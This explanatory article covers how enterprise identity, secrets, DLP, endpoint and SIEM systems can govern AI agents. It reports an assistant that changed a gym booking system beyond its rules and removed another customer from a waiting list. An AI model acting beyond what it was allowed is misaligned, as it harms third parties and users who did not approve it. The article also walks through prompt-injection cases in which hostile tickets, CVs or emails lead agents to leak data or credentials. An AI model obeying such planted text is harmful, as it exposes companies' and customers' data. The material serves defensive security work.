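# Connecting AI agents to enterprise identity, secrets, data-loss, endpoint and security monitoring systems

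## What an agent deployment looks like to existing security systems

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read data, run commands and call services to finish a task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) describes companies using agents for work ranging from information retrieval to software development and security operations. Most of this work requires credentials, and much of it requires access to production data, the live records a business depends on.

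Large companies already have systems that control who may log in, which data may leave and what programs may do on a computer, and they want to use them to govern agents too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, likewise recommends handling agent security within established security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. But it warns that controls designed for human users sometimes suit agents poorly. The extent of the mismatch depends on how an agent works.

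### The agent loop

A language model produces text. It cannot open a file or query a database by itself, so ordinary software around it does that work. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and other agents follow the same pattern:

1. The user makes a request. The agent program puts it into a prompt, together with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the working environment.
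2. The program sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that software outside the model carries out.
3. The program executes the tool call, for example by running a shell command.
4. The program appends the result to the prompt.
5. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call.

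In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model returns a short record with the name of a tool (`shell`), a command (`cat README.md`, which prints the file), a working directory and an identifier. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents under the same identifier. A single request can set off hundreds of such calls before control returns to the user. Some tools come with the agent program, and others come from servers that use MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common protocol for connecting agents to tools and data sources.

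The agent program needs a credential to call the model, and its tools need others, such as a database password in a configuration file, a cloud key in an environment variable, or a login session that an employee opened that morning. Ideally, these stay with the software that executes the tool call, or with a credential broker that adds them to the outgoing request, and the model never receives them. But a tool result can contain a secret, for instance when the agent prints a configuration file, and the secret then remains in the prompt.

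Production data enters the conversation through tool results, and Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, partly so that OpenAI can serve customers who do not want it to store their data. If an agent makes forty tool calls, one per request, and the third returns a customer's record, that record travels to the model provider in 38 requests. The count is lower if Codex compacts the conversation, but the compacted version includes an encrypted item in place of readable history, so inspection tools can read less of it.

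When an agent on an employee's laptop runs `cat README.md`, the company's endpoint monitoring software records a shell process under the employee's account. The identity system records nothing new, because the employee logged in hours ago. The network carries encrypted traffic to a model provider, with the file inside it. These records are accurate, but they don't include the request that led to the command.

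### The five systems and their assumptions

The designers of identity, secrets, data-loss, endpoint and security monitoring systems mostly had in mind either a person who logs in or a program that does only what its code specifies.

- An identity system holds a directory of accounts, checks that whoever logs in owns the account, and decides which applications and data the account can reach. The usual subject is an employee who signs in and then answers for what the account does. Software gets service accounts, whose permissions an administrator fits to a known program.
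- A secrets manager stores secrets (passwords, API keys, tokens and any other value that grants access to whoever holds it), issues them to authenticated callers and logs each request. In the usual design the caller is a program that will use the secret only as its code prescribes.
- DLP (data loss prevention) software recognises sensitive data and blocks or reports its movement. Its typical subject is a person who attaches a file to an email or pastes text into a website.
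- EDR (endpoint detection and response) software runs on a computer, records processes, files and connections, and blocks behaviour that looks like an attack. It depends on a difference between what legitimate programs usually do and what attackers do.
- A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects security records from the other four and from elsewhere, correlates them and raises alerts. Its rules generally treat the account name in a record as the name of whoever acted.

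An agent is software, but nobody can tell from its code what it will do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, observes that programmers write the workflow of traditional software beforehand, whereas an agent decides its workflow from the task and whatever text is in its context. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that even identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and its context varies.

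This undermines the ordinary way of setting permissions. An administrator who sets up a service account can list what the program does and grant exactly that access. How to do this for agents is still an open question. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish "least privilege", the minimum access a task needs, for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo. In the meantime, organisations often grant agents too much access, according to the Australian guidance.

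Because agents choose their actions at run time, they can cause trouble with no attacker present. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that was asked to reserve gym classes. It changed the booking system to reserve them further ahead than the rules allowed, and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. Software that looks for stolen passwords or malicious programs would find little in such a case.

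Agents often act through the login of the person who started them, so the records carry that person's name. Some agents also operate a graphical interface, and the application receives clicks and typing much as it would from an employee. Booth and colleagues therefore want access systems to distinguish agents from humans, which requires each agent to have its own identity in the directory. A separate identity helps with attribution but does not by itself reveal misuse. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, inherits the agent's broad permissions, and then modifies contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent identity performed every action in them.

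### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The procurement attacker broke into a tool, but often an attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it. In prompt injection, the agent follows instructions hidden in that text as if its user had given them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

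David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, disputes the comparison many security professionals make between prompt injection and SQL injection, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection has been. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless application runs them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command so that the database never executes the input. A language model can't enforce such a separation, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens (the small units into which software cuts text) and predicts the next. Developers can lower the success rate of attacks by training a model to favour its instructions, marking untrusted passages or screening for known attacks.

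That is a prediction, and better models could weaken it, but at least one vendor's experience fits it so far. The database company Supabase wrapped its query results in warnings to the model, tested the warnings on weaker models that fall for such attacks more easily, and experimented with classifiers to catch dangerous content. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. A company has little reason to understate its own defences, so the admission deserves some weight. Kim and colleagues find the same weakness in the research literature, where attackers who adapt to a detector often get past it.

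How much the injected text can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do, a problem much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing data.

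The compiler was a deputy that drew authority from both its own permission over the directory and the user's permissions. It had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone later granted the compiler the extra permission. The engineers first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would then give the compiler a capability for the output file, which the user could do only if they already held one.

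An agent is in the compiler's position, but its problem is harder to fix. Hardy's engineers could find where the compiler's code wrote statistics and where it wrote debugging output, and attach the right authority to each. A model receives the company's instructions and a stranger's text together in one prompt. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit the damage with predictable safeguards outside the model. This is the best argument for connecting agents to the five systems, since a firewall rule or an expired password still blocks access when the model has been misled. But an access check alone only establishes whether the deputy's account has permission, and in a confused deputy attack it does.

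David C also cites a design rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Existing security systems can't easily apply this rule because they track which account made a request, not whose text the agent read beforehand. Booth and colleagues list tracking prompts and data sources among the possible subjects of their project.

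A team at General Analysis demonstrated the whole attack on ordinary business software, as Willison (2025) describes. In their scenario, a developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent is connected to a Supabase database through an account that is exempt from row-level security, the rules that limit which rows each account can read. One ticket, written by the attacker, contains instructions. The agent follows them, reads private data and writes it into the ticket, where the attacker can see it. Supabase objected that its row-level security stays in force under MCP, which is true for other accounts but not for the agent's exempt account. Supabase also said, in September 2025, that no customer had reported a leak by this route.

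Willison describes a similar proof of concept that the security company Cato Networks built against Atlassian's support software, again using an outsider's ticket and an insider's privileges. Live products have had the same flaw. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft patched a hole in its 365 Copilot assistant, which researchers named EchoLeak, that could let a crafted email expose company data without anyone clicking on anything. *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, explains that the coding tool Cline used an agent with broad privileges to sort incoming bug reports from December 2025 to February 2026, which left Cline open to attack by anyone with a GitHub account.

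### Three places where agents run

Which of the five systems a company can connect depends on where the agent program runs its loop of assembling prompts and sending tool calls. The model usually runs on a provider's machines wherever the loop runs, although Codex, for example, lets users point it at a different model endpoint.

On an employee's computer, the agent program runs like any other application under the employee's account and can reach the employee's files and open sessions. The company's security software is normally already installed, and some agent programs offer hooks, which are points in the agent's loop where outside software can inspect an action and allow or refuse it. The agent's own protections may cover less than they appear to. For example, the Codex sandbox restricts file and network access only for the shell tool that Codex supplies, and Bolin states that tools from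 MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

In the company's own cloud, the agent runs as a server process or a container. The company controls the machine, the network around it and the account the agent uses, but there is often no employee at a screen who might notice something odd.

Hosted services such as Codex Cloud and Microsoft 365 Copilot run the agent loop on the vendor's machines. The customer cannot install software there, so it depends on the settings and records the vendor chooses to provide, and on what its own databases and applications log when the agent reaches them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may operate outside an agent system's monitoring boundary. With a hosted agent, most of the loop can also be outside the customer's monitoring boundary.

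"Yes" in the table means that a connection point exists, whatever its quality.

| System | Employee's computer | Company's own cloud | Vendor's hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secrets manager | Yes | Yes | Depends on the vendor |
| DLP | Yes | Yes | Depends on the vendor |
| EDR | Yes | Yes, where the company can install software | No |
| SIEM | Yes | Yes | Depends on the vendor |

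### A billing agent

Suppose a company has an agent repair its failed billing jobs. A scheduled program charges customers every night, and some of the charges fail. The agent reads the ticket about a failure, looks up the customer in the production database, finds and fixes the fault in the code repository, and reruns the job. Customers report billing problems through the ticket system, so outsiders can write text that the agent reads. The agent therefore has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out, here by replying to tickets. This setup also goes against advice from the Australian Signals Directorate, which would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and from Supabase, which tells developers never to connect them directly to production data. The company understandably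 connects the agent to production anyway, because the failed charges exist only there.

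## How identity systems tell an agent from its user

The billing agent needs access to the ticket system, the production database and the code repository. If a service relies on the company's identity system, the agent must present an access token, a short-lived record that the identity system signs and the service accepts in place of a password. Every token has a subject, the identity that received it, and an audience, the service that should accept it. Most identity systems issue tokens under OAuth, a standard that gives software limited access to a service without the user's password.

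The subject of an agent's token can be the agent itself or the person it acts for. The company's policies and logs treat these cases very differently.

### Three ways to obtain a token

Microsoft Entra ID, the identity system behind Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud, offers agents three ways to obtain a token.

In delegated access, an employee signs in to an agent application, and the agent then uses the employee's identity to reach other services. Microsoft calls this the most common pattern and gives the example of an agent that reads its user's email. The token's subject is the employee, but the token also identifies the application or agent making the call. The agent can do only what both the employee's access and its own delegated permissions allow, so an agent with permission only to read email can't send any, even if the employee can. The employee's sign-in appears in the ordinary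 user log. Microsoft says the agent's later requests appear among that user's non-interactive sign-ins, in the same log as those of ordinary applications working in the background.

An agent that runs on a schedule has no signed-in employee to act for. It requests a token under its own agent identity, a directory entry that represents one agent, and uses that entry's permissions. Interactive agents sometimes do the same, for instance to call a text-message service that their users can't access. Entra logs these requests with those of other software accounts, which it calls service principals.

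The remaining option is to give the agent its own user account. An administrator creates the account, links it to the agent identity, and can give it a mailbox, a calendar and group memberships, much as for a new employee. The account is then the token's subject, and the account's permissions apply. In its May 2026 best-practice guidance, Microsoft advises companies to create these accounts only for agents that need them, for example to have a mailbox, because the accounts come with licences, group memberships and user-level policies.

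| Way of obtaining a token | Subject | Permissions that apply | Entra log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated access | The employee | The employee's, within the agent's delegated permissions | Non-interactive user sign-ins |
| Agent's own identity | The agent identity | The agent identity's | Service principal sign-ins, marked as an agent identity |
| Agent's user account | The agent's user account | The account's | Non-interactive user sign-ins, marked as an agent's user account |

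Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* gives the log locations for agent identities and agent user accounts. These logs all record requests for tokens, not what an agent does with them. If the billing agent obtains one token and runs forty queries with it, Entra records the sign-in, and only the database can record the queries. Changes to the directory are harder to spot. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, the audit log records "Create service principal" when an agent identity is created and "Create user" when an agent's user account is created, so a search for agents has to include these older event names.

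The billing agent works at night, so giving it its own identity makes sense. The administrator can fit its permissions to the job, and the log shows that an agent asked for access. But any customer who writes a ticket could then trick the agent into misusing those permissions, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Delegated access limits the possible damage when the employee has few permissions. It may increase the damage when a senior engineer starts the agent, because injected instructions could then use far more permissions than the repair needs. Microsoft recommends delegated permissions wherever they suffice, which seems right for an assistant with a user present but doesn't help with a scheduled job.

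### Exchanging one token for another

An agent that acts for an employee usually needs several services, and it should use a separate token for each. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. If a database accepted tokens meant for a ticket system, an attacker who compromised the ticket system could collect those tokens and read the database as the employees they were issued for. Each service therefore has to reject any token whose audience (the service the token is meant for) is a different service. The MCP authorization specification applies the same rule to MCP servers, which must not pass a client's token on to another service.

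The agent needs a legitimate way to get the next token, and the OAuth standard for this is RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, published in 2020. Suppose an employee named Maria asks an agent to look up a failed charge:

1. Maria signs in to the agent application. It receives a token with Maria as the subject and the application as the audience.
2. The application sends this token to the identity system as the "subject token". It can add an "actor token" that proves its own identity. It also specifies the service it wants to reach and the permissions it wants there.
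3. The identity system checks the tokens, applies its policies and issues a new token for that service.
4. The application presents the new token to the service. For another service, it goes back to the identity system.

RFC 8693 allows the new token to take either of two forms. Under impersonation, the service can't distinguish it from a token that Maria obtained herself. Under delegation, a field named `act` identifies the software acting for Maria, as in this simplified example:

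```
{
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "aud": "https://billing.example.com",
  "scope": "charges.read",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" }
}
```

When one agent calls another, the `act` field can record the chain by nesting the earlier agent inside the later one. However, under the standard, services must decide access using only the subject and the current actor, and earlier actors are only informational. A database could log that a planning agent called the billing agent for Maria, but it could not refuse access because of the planning agent.

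The standard fields also don't record whose text the agent has read, so token exchange can't enforce the design rule that David C cites. If text in a customer's ticket leads the agent to look up another customer, the token still correctly shows the billing agent acting for Maria.

### Blueprints and agent identities in Entra

Microsoft's directory scheme for agents, Entra Agent ID, separates credentials from permissions, which an ordinary software account keeps together. A blueprint, which is a template for one kind of agent, holds the credential. The agent identities created from it hold the permissions, and each must prove its link to the blueprint before it can obtain a token for a service.

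Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* sets out the sequence for delegated access:

1. The employee signs in to a client application and receives a user token with the blueprint as its audience. The client sends this token to the agent's software.
2. The agent's software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and specifies which agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns an exchange token.
3. The software makes a new request, now as the agent identity. It submits the exchange token to prove which agent it is, the user token to prove whom it is acting for, and the name of the service it wants.
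4. Entra checks that the user token's audience is the blueprint. It also checks that the exchange token belongs to the blueprint and identifies the agent making the request. If everything matches, Entra issues a token for the service.

Entra rejects a user token issued for any other audience, such as Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. An agent that works under its own identity follows the same procedure without the user token. Microsoft's requests follow the same idea as RFC 8693 but use an older OAuth format, so a developer can't send them unchanged to another vendor's identity system.

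According to Red Canary, a security vendor, a user also gives consent to the blueprint, through its local entry in the directory, before an agent may act for that user. An individual agent identity can't open a consent screen, so an administrator has to approve its delegated permissions in advance on the blueprint, and the agent inherits them.

The blueprint's credential can be a stored secret, a certificate or a federated credential. Microsoft warns against stored secrets in production and prefers managed identities, whose credentials Azure issues and rotates. Software that runs outside Azure can use workload identity federation, in which its host platform signs a token identifying the program and Entra accepts that token instead of a secret. The agent's software then needs no secret to authenticate to Entra, but it still needs any API keys that other services require.

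The split makes it easy to give every agent its own identity, because nobody has to create and rotate a credential for each one. It also makes many agents depend on one credential.

### What Compass Security found

The Swiss company Compass Security tested Entra Agent ID over roughly two weeks and published its results in June 2026. It tried to assign 1,041 permissions, across 79 services, to agent identities. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Compass rated six of the allowed permissions as dangerous. Five concern administrative roles or privileged groups, and the sixth allows changes to applications, including adding credentials. Microsoft blocks a broader permission over applications, but the one it allows can have a similar impact.

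An agent gets these 944 permissions only if an administrator grants them. Most would be normal for some agent to have, so the low share of blocked permissions is not alarming in itself. The six dangerous ones matter more, because they show that a company can't rely on Microsoft's blocklist to catch an administrator's mistake.

Such a mistake can also be hard to spot afterwards. An agent inherits a permission if the blueprint allows it to be inherited and an administrator has granted it to the blueprint's local entry. Compass found that inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity, so someone who checks only there could conclude that an agent with a lot of access has none. To see the inherited permissions, a reviewer has to combine the blueprint's settings with the permissions of its local entry. Microsoft's management guide describes inheritance only for delegated permissions,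 but an agent in the Compass tests also inherited a permission that it could use with no user present.

Because the blueprint's credential can obtain an exchange token for any agent identity under it, a compromise of that credential exposes all of those agents. Compass therefore ran about 460 tests with different roles, owners and permissions to see who can change it, and 60 succeeded. Blueprint owners and holders of two administrator roles, Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator, could perform every action Compass tried on a blueprint. The Cloud Application Administrator role could not control agent objects in these tests, although Microsoft's management guide lists it as sufficient for managing agent identities.

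Blueprint owners do not have to be senior administrators. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a setting that lets any user in the company create a blueprint. If the billing agent shares a blueprint with an agent that has administrative permissions, an owner who manages the billing agent can also take control of the other agent. Microsoft advises keeping unrelated blueprints on separate credentials and separating development from production, which limits the damage to one group of agents.

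A blueprint can also belong to another company, such as a software vendor. The agents and their permissions then exist in the customer's directory, but the vendor holds the credential that can use those permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, inheritance works only within one company's directory, while Compass reports that it works across companies. Both can be true, since the customer's administrator grants the permissions in the customer's directory and the agents inherit them there.

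Compass did not include Conditional Access, Entra's policy engine, in its tests. A policy could have blocked some of these agents from getting tokens, so some companies might not let an agent use everything the results show it can hold.

### What Conditional Access can decide

Conditional Access evaluates a request when Entra issues or refreshes a token. Based on the subject, the audience and conditions such as the risk of compromise, it allows the token, refuses it or imposes a further requirement, which for an employee might be a second login factor. An agent has no phone on which to approve a login, and Microsoft's documentation describes several other limits.

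The only control for an agent's own identity is to block it. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* attributed this in June 2026 to the lack of any interactive remedy, and listed agent risk, an estimate of how likely the agent is to be compromised, as the only condition. Microsoft's example policy still relied on blocking in late November. The administrator blocks all agent identities, exempts the approved ones, and runs the policy in report-only mode before enforcing it. This works well as an allowlist, but it can't express a rule such as "the billing agent may read the database, but only from the company's network". For agent identities, Microsoft's documentation contradicts the claim by TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing agents' connections, that device, location and risk rules apply to agents as they do to any other account.

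Administrators have slightly more controls available for agents' user accounts. Farooque (2026), in *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra*, listed blocking as the only control for these accounts too, and Microsoft's documentation still did so in early June. By mid-June, administrators could also require the account to run on a compliant device, a computer that meets the company's security settings. This helps only if the agent has such a computer, and an agent that runs directly in a cloud service has no device to check.

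A Conditional Access policy aimed at an agent's identity does not apply when the agent works on behalf of a user such as Maria. In this delegated access, the user is the token's subject, so only policies for users apply, according to the documentation recorded by the change tracker in November 2026. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* recommends Conditional Access for stopping agents that perform delegated actions, but this can work only if the administrator aims the policy at the users. The policy can cover either the agent application or the service the agent is trying to reach, but covering the service will usually block Maria's own access to it as well.

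Conversely, a policy for "all users" does not include agents' user accounts, even though they look like users in the directory. Microsoft added in later documentation that targeting groups or roles doesn't include them either. To cover every route, a company needs separate policies for users, agent identities and agents' user accounts.

Conditional Access protects only services that rely on Entra for their tokens. If the billing agent logs in to the production database with a password from a configuration file, or calls a payment service with an API key, Entra issues no token and applies no policy. Conditional Access also has no effect in companies that use Entra's "security defaults", a preset group of basic protections. The trade site KBY Technologies confirmed in *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* on 30 November 2026 that both limits were still in the documentation. It added that companies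 without the necessary licences can see their agent identities but can't apply these policies to them.

Conditional Access can refuse the billing agent a token if the agent is unapproved or appears compromised, but it doesn't check the individual queries the agent makes after receiving one. Some services can react to certain events before a token expires, but those events are unlikely to include a query prompted by a malicious ticket.

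### Designs that cross vendors

Entra's scheme works only when Entra issues the token, but companies run agents on many platforms. Two families of standards address different parts of this problem.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program a name in the form of an address, such as `spiffe://example.com/billing/agent`. Software on the same machine checks facts about the program, such as the container or system account it runs under, and gives it a short-lived certificate or signed token bearing that name. The program needs no stored secret to obtain this. Another service that trusts the issuing organisation's keys can verify the name, whichever cloud the program runs in.

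A SPIFFE name identifies the program that is calling but not the user it is calling for. If one program runs the agent loop for a hundred employees, its SPIFFE name is the same for all of them, so the user's identity has to come from elsewhere. SPIFFE also doesn't determine what the program may do, so a Microsoft research prototype combines it with Conditional Access. *Conditional Access (CA)*, Microsoft's notes from that work, describes a system in which developers define what an agent can do and administrators decide what it may do in their organisation. An administrator's block applies even if the developer's certificate and permission checks would let the agent through. The notes and the product documentation both describe Conditional Access for agents as binary.

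Okta, another large supplier of identity systems, has concentrated on connections between applications. Its Cross App Access uses the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, a specification from the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force. It addresses a common difficulty: an employee uses the company login for both an agent application and, say, a hosted ticket system, but the ticket system issues its own access tokens. Ordinarily the employee would connect the two on a consent screen, and the company's identity system would have no part in that decision. Under the new grant:

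1. The employee signs in to the agent application through the company's identity system, and the application receives proof of the login.
2. The application sends this proof back to the identity system in a token exchange and asks for access to the ticket system.
3. The identity system checks whether the administrator permits this connection for this employee. If so, it issues a signed grant that identifies the employee, the application and the ticket system.
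4. The application gives the grant to the ticket system's authorization server, which issues its own access token.

The administrator can now allow or refuse the connection centrally, and the identity system records it. MCP's extension for enterprise authorization uses the same grant to connect agents to MCP servers. TrueFoundry contrasts this with Entra, where the exchange happens inside one company's directory and the resulting token identifies the actor directly. Okta's approach suits hosted software with its own authorization server, if the other vendor supports the grant. However, it identifies the agent application as a client, and many agents may run behind one client. As with Entra, the identity system decides whether to allow the connection but does not inspect the calls that follow.

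The United States has no official standard yet for choosing among these designs, and the NIST draft by Booth and colleagues sets no requirements. For now, a company is likely to use whichever design its identity supplier and its agents' vendors both support.

### What the registry covers

Microsoft has tried to solve the cross-vendor problem with Agent 365, its central registry and management product for agents. Agent 365 launched in May 2026, and by 17 November organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft is bringing its separate agent registries together under Agent 365, and Entra supplies the agents' identities.

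The count comes from the product's vendor and covers all registered agents, whether or not they are in use. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, now creates an Entra identity for every new agent, with no way to opt out, so many identities were probably registered without anyone deciding to do so. Microsoft evidently expects some to fall idle, since a policy in preview notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. Each agent should also have a sponsor, a person accountable for its purpose. If the sponsor leaves the company, Entra transfers the role to the sponsor's manager.

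In November Microsoft extended Entra identities to agents on other vendors' platforms, including those from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Databricks, Anthropic and OpenAI. An administrator connects a platform once, and Agent 365 then copies its agents into the registry without changes to their code. Supported connections use workload identity federation, so the administrator stores no long-lived secret for them. The feature is in preview, its capabilities differ by platform, and Microsoft expected to finish the rollout in December.

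An Entra identity makes such an agent visible and gives it an owner, but it doesn't necessarily put the agent's access under Entra's control. A Salesforce agent that reads Salesforce records under Salesforce's own permissions may never request a token from Entra, in which case Conditional Access has nothing to evaluate. A company that connects a platform should find out which of the agent's services rely on Entra before it counts the agent as governed.

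Other agents are not in the scheme. Copilot Studio agents created before May 2026 may still use ordinary software accounts, although Microsoft offered a migration tool in August and began automatic migrations in September. Developers can still set up new agents as such accounts, though Microsoft advises against it and warns that blocking all agent identities could lead more teams to do so. Employees also install agents on their own computers without telling anyone, and Microsoft now offers to find these with endpoint tools.

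The controls promised in the same November announcement would restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer while the employee keeps working. They would fix the problem that a policy can't stop Maria's agent without also stopping Maria. But they require the agent to have an identity separate from Maria's, and an agent that uses her open browser session or a database password from her files doesn't have one.

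## How secrets managers supply credentials to agents

The identity system does not control the billing agent's database password or its API key for the payment service. Companies usually keep such secrets in a secrets manager. The secrets manager cannot control a copy of a secret after supplying it, so it matters where the secret is when the agent uses it.

A company can supply a secret for an agent's requests in three ways. Its platform can place the secret in the agent's environment before the agent starts. The agent's software can fetch the secret from the secrets manager when a task requires it. A credential broker can also add the secret to a request after the request leaves the agent. The table shows what an agent could disclose and do under each design after a successful prompt injection.

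| Design | Where the secret is during the request | What a misled agent could disclose | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed in the environment | In a variable or file beside the agent | The secret, which may stay valid for months | Anything the secret permits |
| Fetched on request | In the memory of the program that fetched it | The secret, if the agent can read that program's memory or output | Anything the secret permits until it expires, and then fetch another |
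| Added by a broker | In the broker | Usually only a placeholder | Anything the secret permits at the services the broker covers |

### Secrets placed in the environment

In the simplest design, a deployment tool reads the API key from the secrets manager and writes it to an environment variable, a named value that programs in the same session can read. When the agent runs the payment service's command-line tool, that tool reads the key from the variable and sends it with its request. The secrets manager logs only the read at startup.

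Any command the model runs can also read the environment variable. For example, `env` prints all environment variables, and the next tool call can send the output to an attacker.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) explains that Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents, originally ran model-written code in the same container as the credentials. An attacker could therefore steal tokens by injecting an instruction that got the model to read its own environment, then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower permissions, but decided that this relied on a guess about what a model can't do with a limited token, and that the guess would become less safe as models improved. It moved the credentials out of the container instead.

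Many companies have not done the same. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* (May 2026) says that agents carry their tokens in most production deployments, but this is a journalist's characterisation rather than a count.

### Dynamic secrets in HashiCorp Vault

HashiCorp, which makes the secrets manager Vault, objects to long-lived secrets. Several applications often share one, so logs show a generic service account rather than whose request caused an action. Replacing a shared secret means updating every system that uses it, so companies put it off, and a thief can use a stolen copy for months. HashiCorp's alternative is the dynamic secret, a credential that Vault creates for one caller and that expires after a set time.

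The company's recommended pattern for agents comes from Lynch and Panchal, in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*. An employee asks an agent about a product database, and an MCP server obtains the database credentials:

1. The employee signs in through Entra ID. The agent exchanges the employee's token for one that identifies both the employee and the agent.
2. The agent calls the MCP server with this token. The server validates it and presents it to Vault.
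3. Vault checks that the token's audience is this MCP server and that this agent requested it. It then reads the employee's group memberships from the token and finds the Vault policies attached to those groups.
4. Vault gives the server a short-lived Vault token with those policies.
5. The server asks for credentials for a database role, such as `readwrite`. If the policies allow it, Vault creates a database user with that role's permissions. It returns a username, a password and a lease, which sets how long they last.
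6. The server queries the database as this user and returns the results to the agent.
7. When the lease ends, Vault revokes the credentials.

The lease can be short. In a demonstration application from HashiCorp, each chat session receives its own database credentials, which expire after five minutes.

Vault logs both the login and the request for credentials. In Lynch and Panchal's sample records, the login entry contains an employee's name, Bob, and the policies he received. The request entry contains the database role, the time and the lease. Vault records the database username and password only as keyed hashes, so the log doesn't expose them. An investigator who finds a suspicious username in the database's own log can have Vault hash it, then search Vault's log for the matching request.

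The web application, agent and MCP server also pass a shared correlation ID, which Vault logs with each request. This links the database user to Bob's original question. But the calling software supplies the ID, so a compromised MCP server could falsify it. Bob's name in the login entry is better evidence because it comes from a token that Entra signed.

The sample records also show that the pattern does not limit credentials to what a request needs. Bob asked the agent to "list all products", and Vault issued credentials that could both read from and write to the database. His group's policy allows both, and Vault had no information about his request. If a product description had contained an instruction to change prices and the agent had followed it, the database would have accepted the change. The remaining protection is the MCP server, which might not offer the agent a tool for writing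 to the database.

In this pattern, the password stays in the MCP server's memory, so a misled agent can't easily disclose it. The password could still leak, for example if the server included it in an error message. The protection is much weaker if a developer omits the server and lets the agent call Vault from its own shell, because the model's commands can then read whatever Vault returns.

Lynch and Panchal point out that dynamic secrets also make the application depend on Vault's availability and require the database to handle more connections. A company can instead have Vault periodically change the password of a fixed account, but several sessions may then share that account, which makes it harder to tell who did what.

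### Fetching and expiry in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, can pass a credential directly to the agent's code. In the Google Drive example in AWS's *Obtain OAuth 2.0 access token*, the developer marks a function as needing a Google token. When the function runs, AgentCore takes the token from its store, or asks the user for consent if it has none, and passes the token to the function as an ordinary argument. The token need not enter the model's context, but other code in the same process could read it.

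AgentCore supplies API keys in a similar way. AWS's *GetResourceApiKey* describes a request in which the caller sends the name of a stored key and a token that proves which program is calling, and AgentCore returns the key. The key may have no expiry date. AWS also lets companies keep the key in their existing secrets manager, under their own access policy and rotation schedule. AgentCore picks up a changed key the next time it reads the secret.

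The Google Drive case shows that credential expiry can do little to restrict the agent itself. According to AWS, access tokens often last one or two hours, while the refresh tokens that AgentCore uses to renew them last about 30 days by default. AgentCore renews access without asking the user again. When an access token expires, a thief who copied it and can't get another loses access, but a misled agent can request a new one. An agent can also replace an expired five-minute database account, as long as Vault still accepts the agent's login.

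### Authorization for each Vault request

HashiCorp addressed part of this problem in Vault Enterprise 2.1, released in September 2026. An administrator registers each agent in Vault and can set a ceiling policy, which HashiCorp's *Advancing AI agent security in Vault* describes as the agent's maximum permissions. The agent presents a token from the company's identity system with every request. By default, the token must contain `authorization_details`, a structured description of the access the task needs.

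HashiCorp says that when an agent acts for an employee, Vault grants only the access allowed by all three of the employee's permissions, the agent's maximum permissions and the authorization details. If Bob's token had allowed only reading, Vault would have refused the `readwrite` credentials, even though his group is allowed to have them.

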